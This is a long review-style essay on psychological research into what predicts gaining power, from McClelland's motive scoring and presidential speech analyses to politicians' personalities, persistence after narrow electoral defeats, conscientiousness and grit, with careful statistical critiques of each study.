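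The size of the effect is also hard to believe. The interaction accounted for 10% of the variance in followers' job satisfaction, even though multiplying three noisy motive scores compounds their measurement error. If each score has a reliability of 0.60, the one-week retest figure, the product of three unrelated scores has a reliability of about 0.60³, or 0.22. The true interaction would then have to explain nearly half of the variance in job satisfaction, leaving just over half for pay, colleagues, the work itself and everything else.

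Chance probably inflated the estimate. With 70 leaders and the 11 terms in this regression, an interaction needs to account for about 5% of the variance to reach significance. If the true figure were 1%, every significant result would overstate it at least fivefold.

Steinmann and colleagues tested the interaction on six outcomes and found it significant for four. Three of those four were ratings by each leader's follower of their own job satisfaction, their satisfaction with the leader, and how inspiring and supportive the leader was. These ratings correlated with one another at about 0.7, so they are not independent confirmations. Many of the leaders chose which follower to invite, and were instructed to pick the one they worked with most closely.

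The interaction had no significant effect on the two measures of followers' performance. Followers rated their own performance, and their ratings for doing their assigned work averaged 6.1 out of 7, which left little room for a leader's motives to make a difference on that measure. The 2016 study included inhibition but did not test the interaction of power, affiliation and inhibition that the 2015 study had reported.

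### Whether there can be too much

The results might also conflict because the relationship is curved. If managers do best with a moderate need for power, its correlation with success will be positive in samples mostly below the optimum, negative in samples mostly above it, and zero in samples spread evenly around it.

Kostanić tested this with 201 Croatian managers and 661 of their subordinates. She added the square of the motive score to the regression so that the fitted line could bend. For affiliation, she found an inverted U: subordinates rated managers with a moderate need as more effective, and as making better decisions, than managers with a low or high need. For power, she found curved relations with subordinates' job satisfaction and with managers' rated effectiveness. A curve can level off without turning down, so these results alone do not show that a very strong need for power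 is harmful.

The sample is much larger than Steinmann and colleagues', and most managers had ratings from several subordinates. But the managers chose which subordinates to nominate, and about a third of the nominees never answered. Kostanić also measured the motives with questionnaire items, such as how important it is to hold a leading position where others take one's instructions. Since questionnaire and story scores for power barely correlate, her curves are weak evidence about the motive McClelland and Boyatzis measured.

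### Twenty-six samples and ten ways of scoring power

In *Motives relate to cooperation in social dilemmas but have an inconsistent association with leadership evaluation*, Wolff and Keith (2019) listed every study they knew of on implicit power and affiliation motives and leadership. They found 26 samples with 2,495 people in total and judged it difficult to draw any overall conclusion. An early study suggested that a low need for affiliation helps leaders, but almost all the others, including a reanalysis of the original sample, gave contradictory or inconsistent results. Most studies of power looked at a particular variant of the motive or at a combination with other motives, and researchers had scored it in ten different ways.

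We would expect inconsistent results from samples of this size, which average 96 people, even if the need for power mattered. If noise in the story scores reduces a true correlation of 0.25 to 0.19, a study of 96 people has a 46% chance of finding a significant result. More than half of such studies would find no significant result, and a reviewer who counted them would see mixed evidence.

Pooling the samples would normally solve this problem, because a correlation based on 2,495 people has a margin of error of about 0.04, small enough to tell a useful effect from none. But pooling works only if the studies measured roughly the same thing, which is doubtful when 26 samples were scored with ten methods. Wolff and Keith did not pool them. They suggest that the variety of scoring methods may be why only 2 of the 15 reviews and meta-analyses since 2011 on leaders' individual differences covered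 motives.

Their own research used short questionnaires that separated a "functional" wish for power in order to do good from a "dysfunctional" wish to feel superior, much as McClelland had separated socialized from personalized power. In an online survey of 961 people, those who reported a stronger functional wish were more likely to hold, or have held, a leading position at work (standardized coefficient 0.21, with the other motives held constant). The dysfunctional wish made no difference (−0.03). The results were similar for peers' ratings of leadership competence, though most of these ratings came from friends, relatives and partners.

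The survey took place only once, so people who already managed others may have come to describe their motives as service. A public-spirited wish for power is also the more flattering kind to report. The result is at least consistent with dual-motive theory.

Wolff and Keith also watched 201 people play a version of the board game *Settlers of Catan* in which players can burn oil to expand faster, at the risk of disasters that damage the island for everyone. Players with a stronger dysfunctional power motive caused more oil spills (0.23). Group members were slightly more likely to say that the players who caused spills had taken on a leadership role (0.14). With that impression held constant, however, they rated those players' leadership lower. So a selfish use of power may help someone look like a leader while making the group worse off. The players caused only 45 spills in all, and most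 of the players were students who hardly knew one another.

*Managers motivation profiles measurement and application* maintains that McClelland's work strongly supports the view that effective leaders have a high need for power. Kostanić cites Andersen (2018) for the point that no single motive is central to the theory, because what counts is a manager's profile, the relative strength of the three motives. McClelland's defenders can therefore argue that weak results for power alone, such as the correlation of −0.11 between need for power and income growth, don't contradict the theory, because a high need for power helps some managers and harms others, and the average hides both effects.

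The reply is partly fair. McClelland proposed a combination from the start, so a test of power alone cannot refute his theory. But a theory about combinations has many chances to succeed by luck. Scores for power, affiliation, achievement and inhibition allow 11 interactions, and if none of them were real, a researcher who tested all 11 would still have about a 43% chance of finding at least one significant result. The combinations researchers have favored are also inconsistent. The 1982 pattern includes a low need for affiliation and the patterns in the 2015 and 2016 studies include a high one, while Winter used responsibility instead of affiliation.

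To settle the matter, researchers would have to name one combination in advance and test it on far more people. If a three-way interaction truly explained 5% of the variance in promotions, noise in the story scores would reduce the measured effect to about 1%, and a study would need nearly 800 managers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An expert coder would need between 160 and 400 hours to score their stories. Few researchers could manage that in 1982, but scoring by computer has removed most of the work. The harder part is still waiting for the managers' careers to unfold, unless another company has kept its old files.

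## From 1987: what drives politicians, and who runs again after losing

Heads of government almost never take psychological tests, so David Winter applied his scoring rules to texts that politicians leave behind. He scored the inaugural address of every US president since George Washington for power, achievement and affiliation, according to the University of Michigan's *Political psychologist analyzes what makes Bill and Bob run* (2007), an article about presidential candidates Bill Clinton and Bob Dole. Inaugural addresses are easier to compare than other speeches because presidents give them on the same occasion.

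Coders look for the same kinds of imagery in speeches as in the picture stories. A promise to drive back an enemy counts as power, a call for the finest schools in the world as achievement, and an appeal to friendship between nations as affiliation. Winter divided the number of images by the length of the speech and converted the result to a scale on which presidents average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose a 2,000-word speech contains 16 power images, or 8 per thousand words. If presidents average 5 per thousand with a standard deviation of 2, this president is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and scores 65.

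In Dean Simonton's UC Davis lecture slides (2015), Jimmy Carter scores 73 for achievement, 55 for affiliation and 57 for power, while George W. Bush scores 45, 76 and 72. The seven presidents from Lyndon Johnson to George W. Bush average 61 for achievement, 63 for affiliation and 58 for power, all well above 50. These high averages more plausibly reflect changes in the inaugural address than stronger motives of every kind among modern presidents, so a comparison of Carter with James Madison is partly a comparison of two styles of speech.

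### What Winter found in 1987

In *Leader appeal, leader performance, and the motive profiles of leaders and followers* (1987), Winter asked whether presidents succeed because of their own motives or because their motives match those of the country. He estimated the country's motives at a distance too, from popular writing of each period. For example, a president who talked mostly about friendship would match a decade whose books were full of friendship.

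The match predicted electoral success, so on this evidence a strong need for power helps win votes when the public shares that concern, but not in general. Historians' ratings of greatness and several outcomes involving war and peace were related to the president's own motives, not to the match with society. According to Simonton's summary of this research, the presidents whom historians rate as great tend to score high on both power and achievement. Presidents with a high need for power were also more likely to enter wars and gain territory, and less likely to conclude peace agreements. They had better relations with the press, but more people tried to assassinate them.

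Later researchers tried to explain effectiveness with several motives at once. House, Spangler and Woycke (1990) reported that presidents' motives and charisma together accounted for 37% of the variance in overall performance, 41% in economic performance and 45% in domestic social performance. Spangler and House (1991) tested the leadership motive pattern on presidents and concluded that it was associated with greater effectiveness, as McClelland's theory predicts.

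These percentages are large, but they come from very few presidents, since only 34 men had given an inaugural address by Ronald Reagan's time. If a model of their performance has five predictors (three motives, inhibition and charisma), five columns of random numbers would account for 15% of the variance on average. Adjusting for this would lower the 37% to about 26%. Charisma is also an awkward predictor because biographers already know how a presidency turned out when they describe the president's personality.

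### Whether a speech can reveal a president's motives

Speechwriters help write inaugural addresses, so the scores may not reflect the president's own motives. Winter argues that presidents choose their writers and review such an important text carefully, so the final version still reflects what they care about. That may be true, but implicit motives are supposed to show in spontaneous behavior, and an inaugural address goes through weeks of revision. The scores could reflect the motives a president wants to appear to have, which are closer to explicit motives.

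The power imagery could also reflect the situation. Abraham Lincoln took office in 1861 with states already leaving the Union, and anyone giving his inaugural address would have talked about force and authority. The approach of war can therefore produce both the power imagery and the entry into war that the imagery seems to predict. If historians admire presidents who led the country through a war, the link between power and greatness is partly the same finding as the link between power and war.

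Coders also know the history. An educated American would probably recognize Lincoln's address even with his name removed. Precise scoring rules limit the resulting bias, but a coder who knows that a war followed may be more likely to see a threat in an ambiguous sentence.

With 34 presidents, a study has only about a 30% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.25. Simonton mentions about ten outcomes in his slides, and testing three motives against each gives about 30 correlations, of which one or two should be significant by chance. The individual findings about vetoes, cabinet turnover or assassination attempts therefore deserve little confidence.

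Winter's data also cannot show whether presidents want power more than senators and governors who never became president, because his sample includes only presidents. Researchers could get closer to an answer by scoring the convention speeches of losing nominees. In 1996 Winter compared two rivals and found that power imagery had become more prominent in Clinton's speeches and less prominent in Dole's. Such changes make it harder to treat a score from a single speech as a measure of a lasting disposition.

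The link with conflict has since received much broader support. *Implicit motives and conflict intensity* (2026), a meta-analysis in the June 2026 issue of *Political Psychology*, pools 24 studies (N = 1,258) that compared documents from high-intensity conflicts, such as those that ended in war, and low-intensity ones, such as those that ended peacefully. Power imagery was 0.55 standard deviations higher in the high-intensity documents (p = 0.004). If scores follow a bell curve, a random document from an intense conflict would contain more power imagery than a random one from a milder conflict about 65% of the time. The result held up after checks for publication bias and unusually influential samples. The difference for affiliation was −0.19 and not significant (p = 0.304), so the idea that affiliation motives promote peace has much weaker support.

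This meta-analysis is the best evidence that scoring political texts for power measures something real. But it covers how people use power rather than how they gain it, and the documents may reflect the conflict as much as the writers' personalities.

### Who stands for office

Questionnaires avoid the speechwriter problem and allow comparisons with ordinary citizens. The political scientist Richard Hanania emailed a Big Five questionnaire to thousands of US state politicians and compared the 278 who answered with 2,586 members of the public of similar age (Jarrett, 2017, *US politicians differed from the public on each of the five main personality traits*). The politicians were more extraverted, conscientious and agreeable, but less neurotic and less open to experience. The differences were largest for neuroticism and extraversion.

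In *The personalities of Danish MPs*, Asbjørn Nørgaard and Robert Klemmensen compared 81 Danish members of parliament with 3,612 voters. The MPs were also more extraverted and conscientious than the voters, but they were more open, not less. Extraversion is the more reliable difference, while the difference in openness may depend on the country or on who answers the survey.

The Danish study also asked MPs how much they aspired to power. Extraversion as a whole was unrelated to this aspiration, because only one of its two aspects, assertiveness, was related to it, while the other, enthusiasm, was not. Suppose, for illustration, that assertiveness correlates 0.30 with wanting power, enthusiasm correlates zero with it, and the two aspects correlate 0.50 with each other. Their average then correlates only 0.17 with wanting power, too little to reach significance with 81 people. A study that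 measures only the Big Five could therefore miss the part of extraversion that matters most for ambition.

To separate the traits that lead people to run from those that help them win, researchers need to study losing candidates and people who have only thought about running. Dynes, Hassell and Miles found in a nationally representative US survey that extraverted and open people were more likely to consider running for office (*The Personality of the Politically Ambitious*). People who score high on Machiavellianism also report more political ambition, according to survey research at Susquehanna University.

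*Personality and political careers* (2020), by Colin Scott and Mike Medeiros, examines both who runs and who wins, using data on 1,193 municipal candidates from two Canadian provinces and 1,665 other citizens. The candidates were more extraverted, open and emotionally stable than the citizens, but the winners were less open than the losers, as The Psychologist reports. If openness leads people to run but lowers their chance of winning, comparing officeholders with the public could show almost no difference in openness, even though the trait matters at both stages.

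The stages can also differ between men and women. Dynes, Hassell and colleagues (2019), in *Personality and Gendered Selection Processes in the Political Pipeline*, surveyed 1,939 members of the US public and 2,354 mayors, city councilors and other municipal officials. Women were less interested in running than men with the same personality, but the same traits were associated with interest in both sexes. Among officeholders, women were slightly more extraverted and much more conscientious than men, but these differences did not appear among people who only wanted to run. Women may therefore need to be more conscientious than men to get through a campaign and win.

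Politicians' answers to personality questionnaires are open to doubt. In *House of Cards or West Wing?*, 239 candidates for the Danish parliament described themselves as far more honest and humble than ordinary citizens did. They may be, but people who spend months presenting themselves to voters may keep doing so in a questionnaire, which would also inflate their scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness.

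It is also unclear whether the profile is specific to politicians. *Do birds of a feather flock together?* compared Danish local politicians with senior bureaucrats and found only small differences, on average less than half as large as those between Danish elected officials and the public. Extraversion and emotional stability may help people get many kinds of responsible jobs.

### Finnish conscripts who later ran for office

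The best evidence on motives comes from tests that future politicians took long before they entered politics. In *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection*, Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues (2022) linked the tests that the Finnish army gives conscripts, usually at around 18, to municipal elections between 1996 and 2017. In the personality test, conscripts agree or disagree with 218 statements. Its leadership motivation scale measures how much a man likes to take charge of groups and influence others, an explicit motive close to the need for power. The achievement striving scale covers wanting to do well and being ready to make sacrifices for success, and the activity-energy scale covers working fast and vigorously.

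The table shows differences between groups in standard deviations.

| Test score at about 18 | Losing candidates compared with the population | Winners compared with losing candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership motivation | +0.34 | +0.10 |
| Achievement striving | +0.23 | +0.13 |
| Activity-energy | +0.14 | +0.20 |
| Self-confidence | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| Verbal reasoning | +0.21 | +0.14 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | +0.16 | +0.17 |
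| Visuospatial reasoning | +0.09 | +0.02 |

Leadership motivation predicts who runs for office more strongly than who wins. Assuming bell-shaped distributions of equal spread, a man two standard deviations above the mean on leadership motivation is about four times as likely to become a candidate as a man two below it. If both run, his odds of winning are only about 1.5 times as good. Activity-energy shows the reverse pattern. With the same gap in activity-energy, the more energetic man is less than twice as likely to run, but his odds of winning are more than twice as good.

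When Jokela and colleagues analysed all the traits together, leadership motivation, achievement striving and dutifulness (honesty and respect for social norms) were the strongest predictors of selection. Verbal reasoning mattered most among the ability scores, and selection on general intelligence was about as strong as among Swedish politicians. Candidates for the national parliament scored much higher than even local candidates. The differences also appeared within social classes, so family background cannot explain all of them.

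Finnish voters choose an individual candidate, and parties usually list their candidates alphabetically, so the second column mostly reflects voters' choices. Voters never see the test scores, but they may respond to a vigorous campaign, or to a good education and career that the tested traits helped a candidate achieve.

Political experience cannot have changed answers given at age 18, but the tests may have affected careers. Unlike AT&T, which kept its results secret, the Finnish army uses its scores to help choose conscripts for officer training. A conscript who wanted to be an officer had a reason to say he liked to lead, and the training may have given him skills and contacts that helped him in politics. The data also exclude women, and a seat on a municipal council carries only modest power.

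### Running again after a narrow defeat

A candidate's decision to run again after losing measures persistence more directly than a questionnaire does. Economists and political scientists study this decision in close elections, where chance largely decides who wins. Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, because candidates who lose badly are often less well known and less well funded, and have good reason to give up.

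Wasserman (2021), in *Gender Differences in Politician Persistence*, applied this design to first-time candidates for city, county and school district offices in California. If a city council has three open seats, she compares the candidate who finishes third with the one who finishes fourth. The margin is the difference between their shares of the vote, positive for the winner and negative for the loser. She then estimates how the probability of running again within four years changes with the margin, separately for winners and losers, and extends both lines to a margin of zero:

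effect of losing = P(runs again | barely lost) − P(runs again | barely won)

The method fails if some candidates can turn a narrow loss into a narrow win, for example with better lawyers in a recount. That would produce too many narrow winners and too few narrow losers, but Wasserman found no such imbalance. Narrow winners and losers had also run for similar offices and received similar numbers of votes.

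Among the winners, 51% ran again within four years. Losing reduced that probability by 19 percentage points, which implies that about 32% of the narrowest losers, who had come within a few votes of office, ran again in that period.

Among all first-time candidates, including those who lost badly, 31% won, 28% ran again within four years, and 15% ran again and won. So more than half of the repeat candidates won, compared with fewer than a third of first-time candidates. Many of the repeat candidates were officeholders defending their seats, so this comparison exaggerates the reward for persistence, and a loser who tries again should expect much worse odds.

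The design also shows that success causes persistence. In a hypothetical group of 100 candidates who barely win and 100 who barely lose, with the same motives on average, 51 of the winners and 32 of the losers have run again after four years. A biographer who studied only these 83 candidates would find that 61% had won their first race, and might credit those wins to determination, even though winning had made the candidates more likely to run again. Researchers who use the length of a political career as a sign of drive make the same mistake.

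*Men and women candidates are similarly persistent after losing elections* (Bernhard and de Benedictis-Kessner, 2021) covers a much larger set of elections, with 212,805 candidates between 1950 and 2018. The table shows how much less likely losing candidates were than winners to run again, in percentage points.

| Elections | All candidates | Men in close races | Women in close races |
|---|---|---|---|
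| State legislatures | 51 | 38 | 39 |
| California local offices | 18 | 13 | 13 |
| Mayors nationwide | 47 | 20 | 32 |

The gaps are smaller in close races because part of the difference between all winners and all losers comes from the kind of people they are. Still, losing by a few votes can lower a state legislative candidate's probability of running again by 38 percentage points. Some of that effect is an artifact, because in the state and mayoral data Bernhard and de Benedictis-Kessner could observe only further runs for the same kind of office. A candidate who lost a state legislative race and then ran for Congress would count as having quit. Winning also makes the next campaign easier, so the gap combines discouragement after a defeat with the advantages of already holding office.

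The two studies reached different conclusions about whether losing deters women more than men. Wasserman found that defeat reduced the probability of running again by 16 points for men and about 25 for women, while Bernhard and de Benedictis-Kessner found no significant difference between men and women in any of their three sets of elections. The results may differ partly because Wasserman counted only runs within four years, while Bernhard and de Benedictis-Kessner counted any later run in their data. The 12-point difference among mayors could also be real, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell (p = 0.117).

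Further studies suggest that persistence depends partly on the setting and is not simply a fixed trait of the candidate. In *Up the Political Ladder* (2021), Wasserman found no gender difference among candidates for state legislatures. In *Gender differences in re-contesting decisions* (2023), Peveri and Sangnier found that women in French municipal elections were less likely than men to run again after a narrow defeat, but at least as likely to do so after a victory. In California, the gap was 11 to 17 points for city councils and only 5 or 6 for school boards, where women held nearly half the seats. It was also smaller among candidates who had held office before.

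None of these election studies measured the candidates' motives or personalities, so they cannot show whether those who ran again wanted power more, were more conscientious or just had more money and free time. It is also unclear whether the candidates who quit would have won if they had run again. Wasserman calculated how women's share of first-time officeholders would change if women were as persistent as men after a defeat. It would rise by 3 percentage points if the women who quit had the same chances as those who ran again, but not at all if they would have lost anyway. The same uncertainty applies to persistence in general, because candidates who give up may have judged their chances correctly.

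## From 1991: conscientiousness and grit

For decades, psychologists have asked employees, cadets and schoolchildren how hard they usually work and how easily they give up, mostly in questionnaires on conscientiousness.

Until the 1990s, results were hard to combine because each questionnaire divided personality differently. Barrick and Mount (1991), in *The Big Five Personality Dimensions and Job Performance*, sorted the scales from earlier studies into the Big Five and pooled the correlations. They compared five groups (professionals, police officers, managers, salespeople, and skilled and semi-skilled workers) on job performance, training performance, and personnel data such as pay and turnover. Conscientiousness was the only trait related to all three outcomes in all five groups. Extraversion was related to performance among managers and salespeople, whose work is largely dealing with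 others, but many of the remaining correlations were below 0.10.

The correlation between conscientiousness and job performance was about 0.22 after corrections for measurement error and range restriction. If both variables follow a bell curve, about 57% of people with above-average conscientiousness perform better than average, compared with 43% of those below average. An employer who hires hundreds of people can benefit from that difference, but it is a weak basis for predicting how one person will perform.

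The effect on power could be smaller still, because promotion depends on more than good performance. Suppose conscientiousness affects promotion only by improving performance, and performance correlates 0.30 with the level a person eventually reaches. Conscientiousness would then correlate about 0.07 (0.22 × 0.30) with that level. Someone two standard deviations above the mean on conscientiousness would have a 1.4% chance of reaching the top 1%, compared with 1% for people in general. Conscientiousness may also help in other ways, such as getting people through a long education, so this calculation cannot replace a study of whole careers.

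Judge, Higgins and colleagues (1999), in *The Big Five Personality Traits, General Mental Ability, and Career Success*, used data from the Intergenerational Studies, three research projects that followed people from early childhood to retirement. Conscientious people were more satisfied with their jobs and had higher incomes and more prestigious occupations. Income and occupational status also rose with mental ability and fell with neuroticism. Personality still predicted success when Judge and colleagues held mental ability constant.

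Adult personality was more strongly related to success than childhood personality, but each improved the prediction. The childhood result is better evidence that personality affects success, because the adult result may partly reflect the effect of careers on personality, as in Li and colleagues' study of new supervisors. Occupational status is also an imperfect measure of power, since a surgeon has high status and a high income but may direct only a few people.

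### A century of studies of work

*A century of research on conscientiousness at work* (Wilmot and Ones, 2019) pooled 92 meta-analyses covering 175 variables and more than 1.1 million participants. Conscientiousness had a desirable relation to 98% of the variables, with an average correlation of 0.20. The variables included leadership, but also job satisfaction, career adaptability and quality of life (University of Minnesota, *Conscientiousness is top personality predictor of positive career and work-related outcomes*), so the average is a poor estimate for any one of them.

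Wilmot and Ones grouped the variables with the largest effects into themes, the first of which was motivation for goal-directed performance. Conscientious people also preferred predictable environments and did especially well when the goals were conventional. These conditions are more typical of an accounts department than of a struggle for party leadership, where the rules can change in a week and nobody assigns the tasks.

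In the University of Toronto's *Being conscientious is one of the strongest predictors of success*, Wilmot says conscientiousness is particularly good at predicting the absence of destructive and disruptive behavior at work. This could matter more over a career than in any single year, because one serious lapse can end a career built on twenty years of good work.

Wilmot also says that conscientiousness appears to have a weaker effect on performance in highly complex jobs. Cognitive ability, by contrast, predicts performance better as jobs become more complex, according to Wilmot and Ones (2021). Running a ministry or a large company is among the most complex jobs. If both patterns hold at that level, intelligence matters more relative to diligence as people rise.

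There are at least two possible explanations for the weaker effect. Complex work may reward people who drop a plan when circumstances change, which a very orderly person might be slow to do. Or people in complex jobs may differ less in conscientiousness because they all had to finish a long education first. If their scores spread only 80% as widely as the population's, a correlation of 0.22 would fall to 0.18 even if the trait's effect on performance stayed the same. The finding concerns how well people do a complex job, and conscientiousness could still help them get one.

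Zell and Lesick (2021) reached a similar conclusion about the Big Five from 54 meta-analyses of performance at work, in education and on other tasks. These included 2,028 studies with 554,778 participants. According to PsyPost's *Synthesis of over 50 meta-analyses examines link between Big Five personality*, the effect of conscientiousness was at least 46% larger than that of any other Big Five trait, although all the effects were small. The two reviews draw on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than one might expect from the totals.

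### What grit adds to the idea

Conscientiousness covers punctuality, tidiness and caution as well as effort. The psychologist Angela Duckworth wanted to measure only whether people stay with one demanding aim for years. In *Grit*, Duckworth, Peterson and colleagues (2007) defined grit as perseverance and passion for long-term goals.

Duckworth (2014) cites Francis Galton, who in 1869 distinguished self-denial in the face of "hourly temptations" from zeal and the capacity for hard labor. Galton thought that zeal and this capacity, together with talent, made high achievers. Psychologists now call the self-denial he described self-control, and the combination of zeal and capacity for hard labor corresponds to grit. A law student who turns off the television to finish an essay is exercising self-control. If she has wanted to be a judge since she was fifteen and has chosen her courses and jobs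 accordingly, she also has grit.

The original questionnaire has 12 statements, and people rate on a five-point scale how well each one describes them. Six statements measure perseverance of effort. They describe finishing what one begins, carrying on after setbacks and having reached a goal that took years of work. The other six describe being distracted from old projects by new ones, or being obsessed with an idea for a short time and then losing interest. These measure consistency of interests, so agreeing with them lowers the score.

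The overall score is the average of all 12 answers, so it can hide large differences. A politician who never gives up but changes causes every two years might average 4.8 on perseverance and 2.2 on consistency, for an overall score of 3.5. Someone moderately persistent and moderately steady could get the same score by averaging 3.5 on both, but would probably have a very different career.

Duckworth, Peterson and colleagues tested whether the scale predicted educational attainment in two samples of adults (1,545 and 690 people), grades among 138 Ivy League undergraduates, and success among two classes of cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy (1,218 and 1,308 people), and 175 contestants in the National Spelling Bee. Grit accounted for an average of 4% of the variance in success, equivalent to a correlation of 0.20. It was not positively related to IQ. It was highly correlated with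 conscientiousness, but still improved the prediction of success after the researchers accounted for both IQ and conscientiousness.

The West Point result attracted the most attention. New cadets spend their first summer in a hard initiation called Beast Barracks, and grittier cadets were less likely to drop out of it. The academy's admissions index, the Whole Candidate Score, combines entrance exam scores, class rank, demonstrated leadership and physical aptitude. It did not predict who would stay, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *True Grit*.

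That comparison favors grit because West Point selects applicants partly on the Whole Candidate Score but not on the grit questionnaire. This restricts the range of Whole Candidate Scores among admitted cadets, which weakens the score's correlation with later outcomes. The score could still be useful for choosing cadets.

A later study of spellers, *Deliberate Practice Spells Success*, examined how grit might produce success by comparing three ways of preparing for the National Spelling Bee: studying and memorizing words alone, being quizzed by someone else, and reading for pleasure. Studying alone best predicted performance, although the children rated it the most effortful and least enjoyable. Grittier children did more of it, which statistically accounted for the link between their grit and their results.

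This mechanism is plausible for any skill that improves with dull practice, including some political and business skills, such as learning the rules of procedure or remembering the names of local party members. But a speller knows what the contest will require and rivals can't change it, while someone competing for power may practice for years and then lose because a patron retired.

### The case that grit is conscientiousness renamed

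*Much ado about grit* (Credé, Tynan and Harms, 2017) pooled 584 effect sizes from 88 independent samples totalling 66,807 people. Grit was only moderately correlated with performance and with retention (staying in a course or job). Its correlation with conscientiousness was 0.84 after correction for measurement error.

Two predictors that overlap this much leave little for each other to explain. If grit and conscientiousness each correlate 0.20 with an outcome and 0.84 with each other, the variance that they explain together is:

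R² = (0.20² + 0.20² − 2 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.84) / (1 − 0.84²) ≈ 0.0435

Conscientiousness alone explains 0.20², or 4.0%, of the variance, so adding grit raises the total by about a third of a percentage point. But this gain is sensitive to small differences between the two traits' correlations with the outcome. If grit correlated 0.25 with the outcome and conscientiousness still 0.20, grit would add 2.3 points. So although a strong overlap between the traits is a good reason to doubt that grit adds much, each outcome needs its own test.

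Credé and colleagues also found that perseverance of effort predicted performance clearly better than consistency of interests did, and that it predicted academic performance even when they controlled for conscientiousness. They found no support for treating the two subscales as parts of a single higher trait. With only two subscales, a model that puts grit above both fits the data exactly as well as one in which they are correlated, so a good fit cannot establish that grit is a single trait.

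These findings are a problem for the original theory, which held that long-term passion distinguishes grit from hard work. The passion subscale predicts poorly, and the perseverance subscale, which predicts better, is hard to distinguish from conscientiousness. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) found that correlations among the facets of grit and conscientiousness ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and concluded that perseverance cannot be separated from the factors underlying a standard conscientiousness questionnaire. Ponnock (2020) calls this a jangle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that two measures differ because they have different names.

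Popular accounts of grit had claimed much more than the data supported. *The Weak Case for Grit*, in Nautilus, quotes Duckworth's statement that grit "beats the pants off" older measures. It objects that many of her examples came from studies that did not compare grit with conscientiousness, or in which grit did no better than traditional measures.

Some later research finds more support for the perseverance subscale. *Putting the Goal Back into Grit* cites studies that followed Finnish pupils from grade 6 to 9 and Chinese pupils from grade 4 to 6. In both, grit predicted school achievement after the researchers controlled for earlier achievement and for conscientiousness or self-control, and perseverance accounted for most of the effect. *The keys to success*, a 2026 paper on selection for special forces, still describes grit's contribution beyond standard personality measures as controversial.

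The consistency subscale may also be weak because its questions ask whether a person's interests change in general, without naming a goal. Someone who takes up and drops a new hobby every winter, but has wanted to be a senator since college, could score low. A scale that asked how long the person had wanted to be a senator, and what they had given up for it, might predict that career better. We cannot test this with the grit studies of school grades, because few pupils have pursued an ambition for decades.

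### What grit predicts at West Point and in a general population

Duckworth, Quirk and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive and noncognitive predictors of success*, studied West Point cadets again, using a decade of data on 11,258 of them. They measured cognitive ability, physical ability and grit before training began. Cognitive ability best predicted academic and military grades, but grit and physical ability were better than cognitive ability at predicting whether cadets completed the initiation and whether they graduated in four years.

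The sample is large enough that grit's link with staying is unlikely to be a fluke, which answers one criticism of the early research. The main criticism remains, because the study compared grit with cognitive and physical ability rather than conscientiousness. A conscientiousness questionnaire might have predicted graduation just as well.

The size of the benefit also depends on how many people quit. Only about 3% of cadets drop out during the six-week initiation, according to PsyBlog. If one standard deviation more grit raised the odds of staying by half, completion would rise from 97% to 98%. In a course where half the participants quit, the same increase in the odds would raise completion from 50% to 60%.

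*The grit effect* examined a 24-day selection course for US Army special operations forces. About half the candidates withdraw voluntarily, although all have passed a 30-day preparation course. Grittier candidates were more likely to finish, with general intelligence and physical fitness held constant. Competition for high office is more like the selection course than the initiation, because most people who start out give up or lose.

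In another West Point study, Wetzler (2024) found that entrance exam scores were the best predictor of cadets' grades, although grit also contributed. In the 2019 study, cognitive ability predicted military grades better than grit did. These grades cover training and leadership duties, so they are that study's closest measure of leadership. On this evidence, grit helps cadets stay at West Point more than it helps them outperform their peers.

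Duckworth and colleagues also found that cadets with higher cognitive ability had less grit. PsyBlog suggests that clever people may develop less determination because they face fewer challenges. But admissions alone could produce this pattern. If a college admits the top half of applicants on the sum of two unrelated qualities, the two will correlate −0.47 among the students it admits, because anyone weak in one had to be strong in the other. West Point doesn't score applicants for grit, but it considers class rank and leadership record, and grit helps applicants with both. The negative correlation is therefore poor evidence about how drive and intelligence are related in the population.

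A German study from 2019 avoids this problem by using a broad population sample. *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale* found that grit was associated with income and job prestige, even after controlling for cognitive ability, education and social background. But cognitive ability was about three times as strongly associated with income and prestige. Grit predicted job satisfaction and especially working overtime better than cognitive ability did, and the two were about equally related to how many training courses people took.

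The German results contradict the claim that grit matters more than intelligence for success, at least for income and prestige. According to the study, highly selected groups in very competitive settings could be different. People competing for the top posts in politics and business are such a group. If they are all intelligent enough for the job, differences in persistence could matter more to who succeeds, but the German sample cannot show whether they do.

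### Diligence at assigned work and persistence toward power

The overtime result points to a wider problem with using these measures to explain power. A person can work hard at whatever a superior assigns without trying to get the superior's job. Suppose one civil servant finishes every file on time for thirty years and turns down a move because her office is short of staff. Another does adequate work, applies for every vacancy above him and changes ministries three times to find one. The first would probably score higher on conscientiousness, but the second has a better chance of running a department.

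*Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes* reviews research on how conscientiousness could both help and hinder upward job changes. Conscientiousness includes striving for achievement, and employees who do this move up more often and advance further in management. But it also includes dutifulness and deliberation, which may keep people loyal to their current job. Meta-analytic findings suggest that conscientious people are less likely to leave their jobs. They also tend to be more satisfied at work, which gives them less reason to look for something better.

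If one part of conscientiousness helps people advance and another holds them back, a total score can hide both effects, much as the overall extraversion score hid the link between assertiveness and aspiring to power among Danish MPs. A researcher using a short questionnaire might then conclude that conscientiousness hardly matters for getting ahead.

The evidence on dutifulness is mixed, though. Among the Finnish conscripts in Jokela and colleagues' study, it was one of the strongest predictors of political selection. Dutifulness may help in an election because voters prefer candidates who seem honest and law-abiding, but it may slow a career inside an organization because employers are content to keep a dutiful employee in the same job.

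Persistence could also matter because its effect accumulates over many small decisions not to quit. Suppose a career has ten points at which people might leave. If ordinary people have a 90% chance of staying at each point, about 35% of them would remain after the tenth. If more persistent people have a 94% chance, about 54% would remain. The difference at any one point would be hard to detect, but the more persistent people would be about one and a half times as likely to still be competing when the top job becomes vacant.

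The calculation leaves out the drawbacks of staying. A cadet who leaves West Point may have found a career that suits her better, and a candidate who keeps running in a district he can't win may be wasting years he could have spent rising elsewhere. Retention studies count finishing as success and leaving as failure, so they cannot distinguish useful persistence from stubbornness. Someone seeking power would need to keep that aim but be willing to give up a particular route to it. The grit scale has items on finishing what one begins and keeping the same interests, but none on changing the method when it fails.

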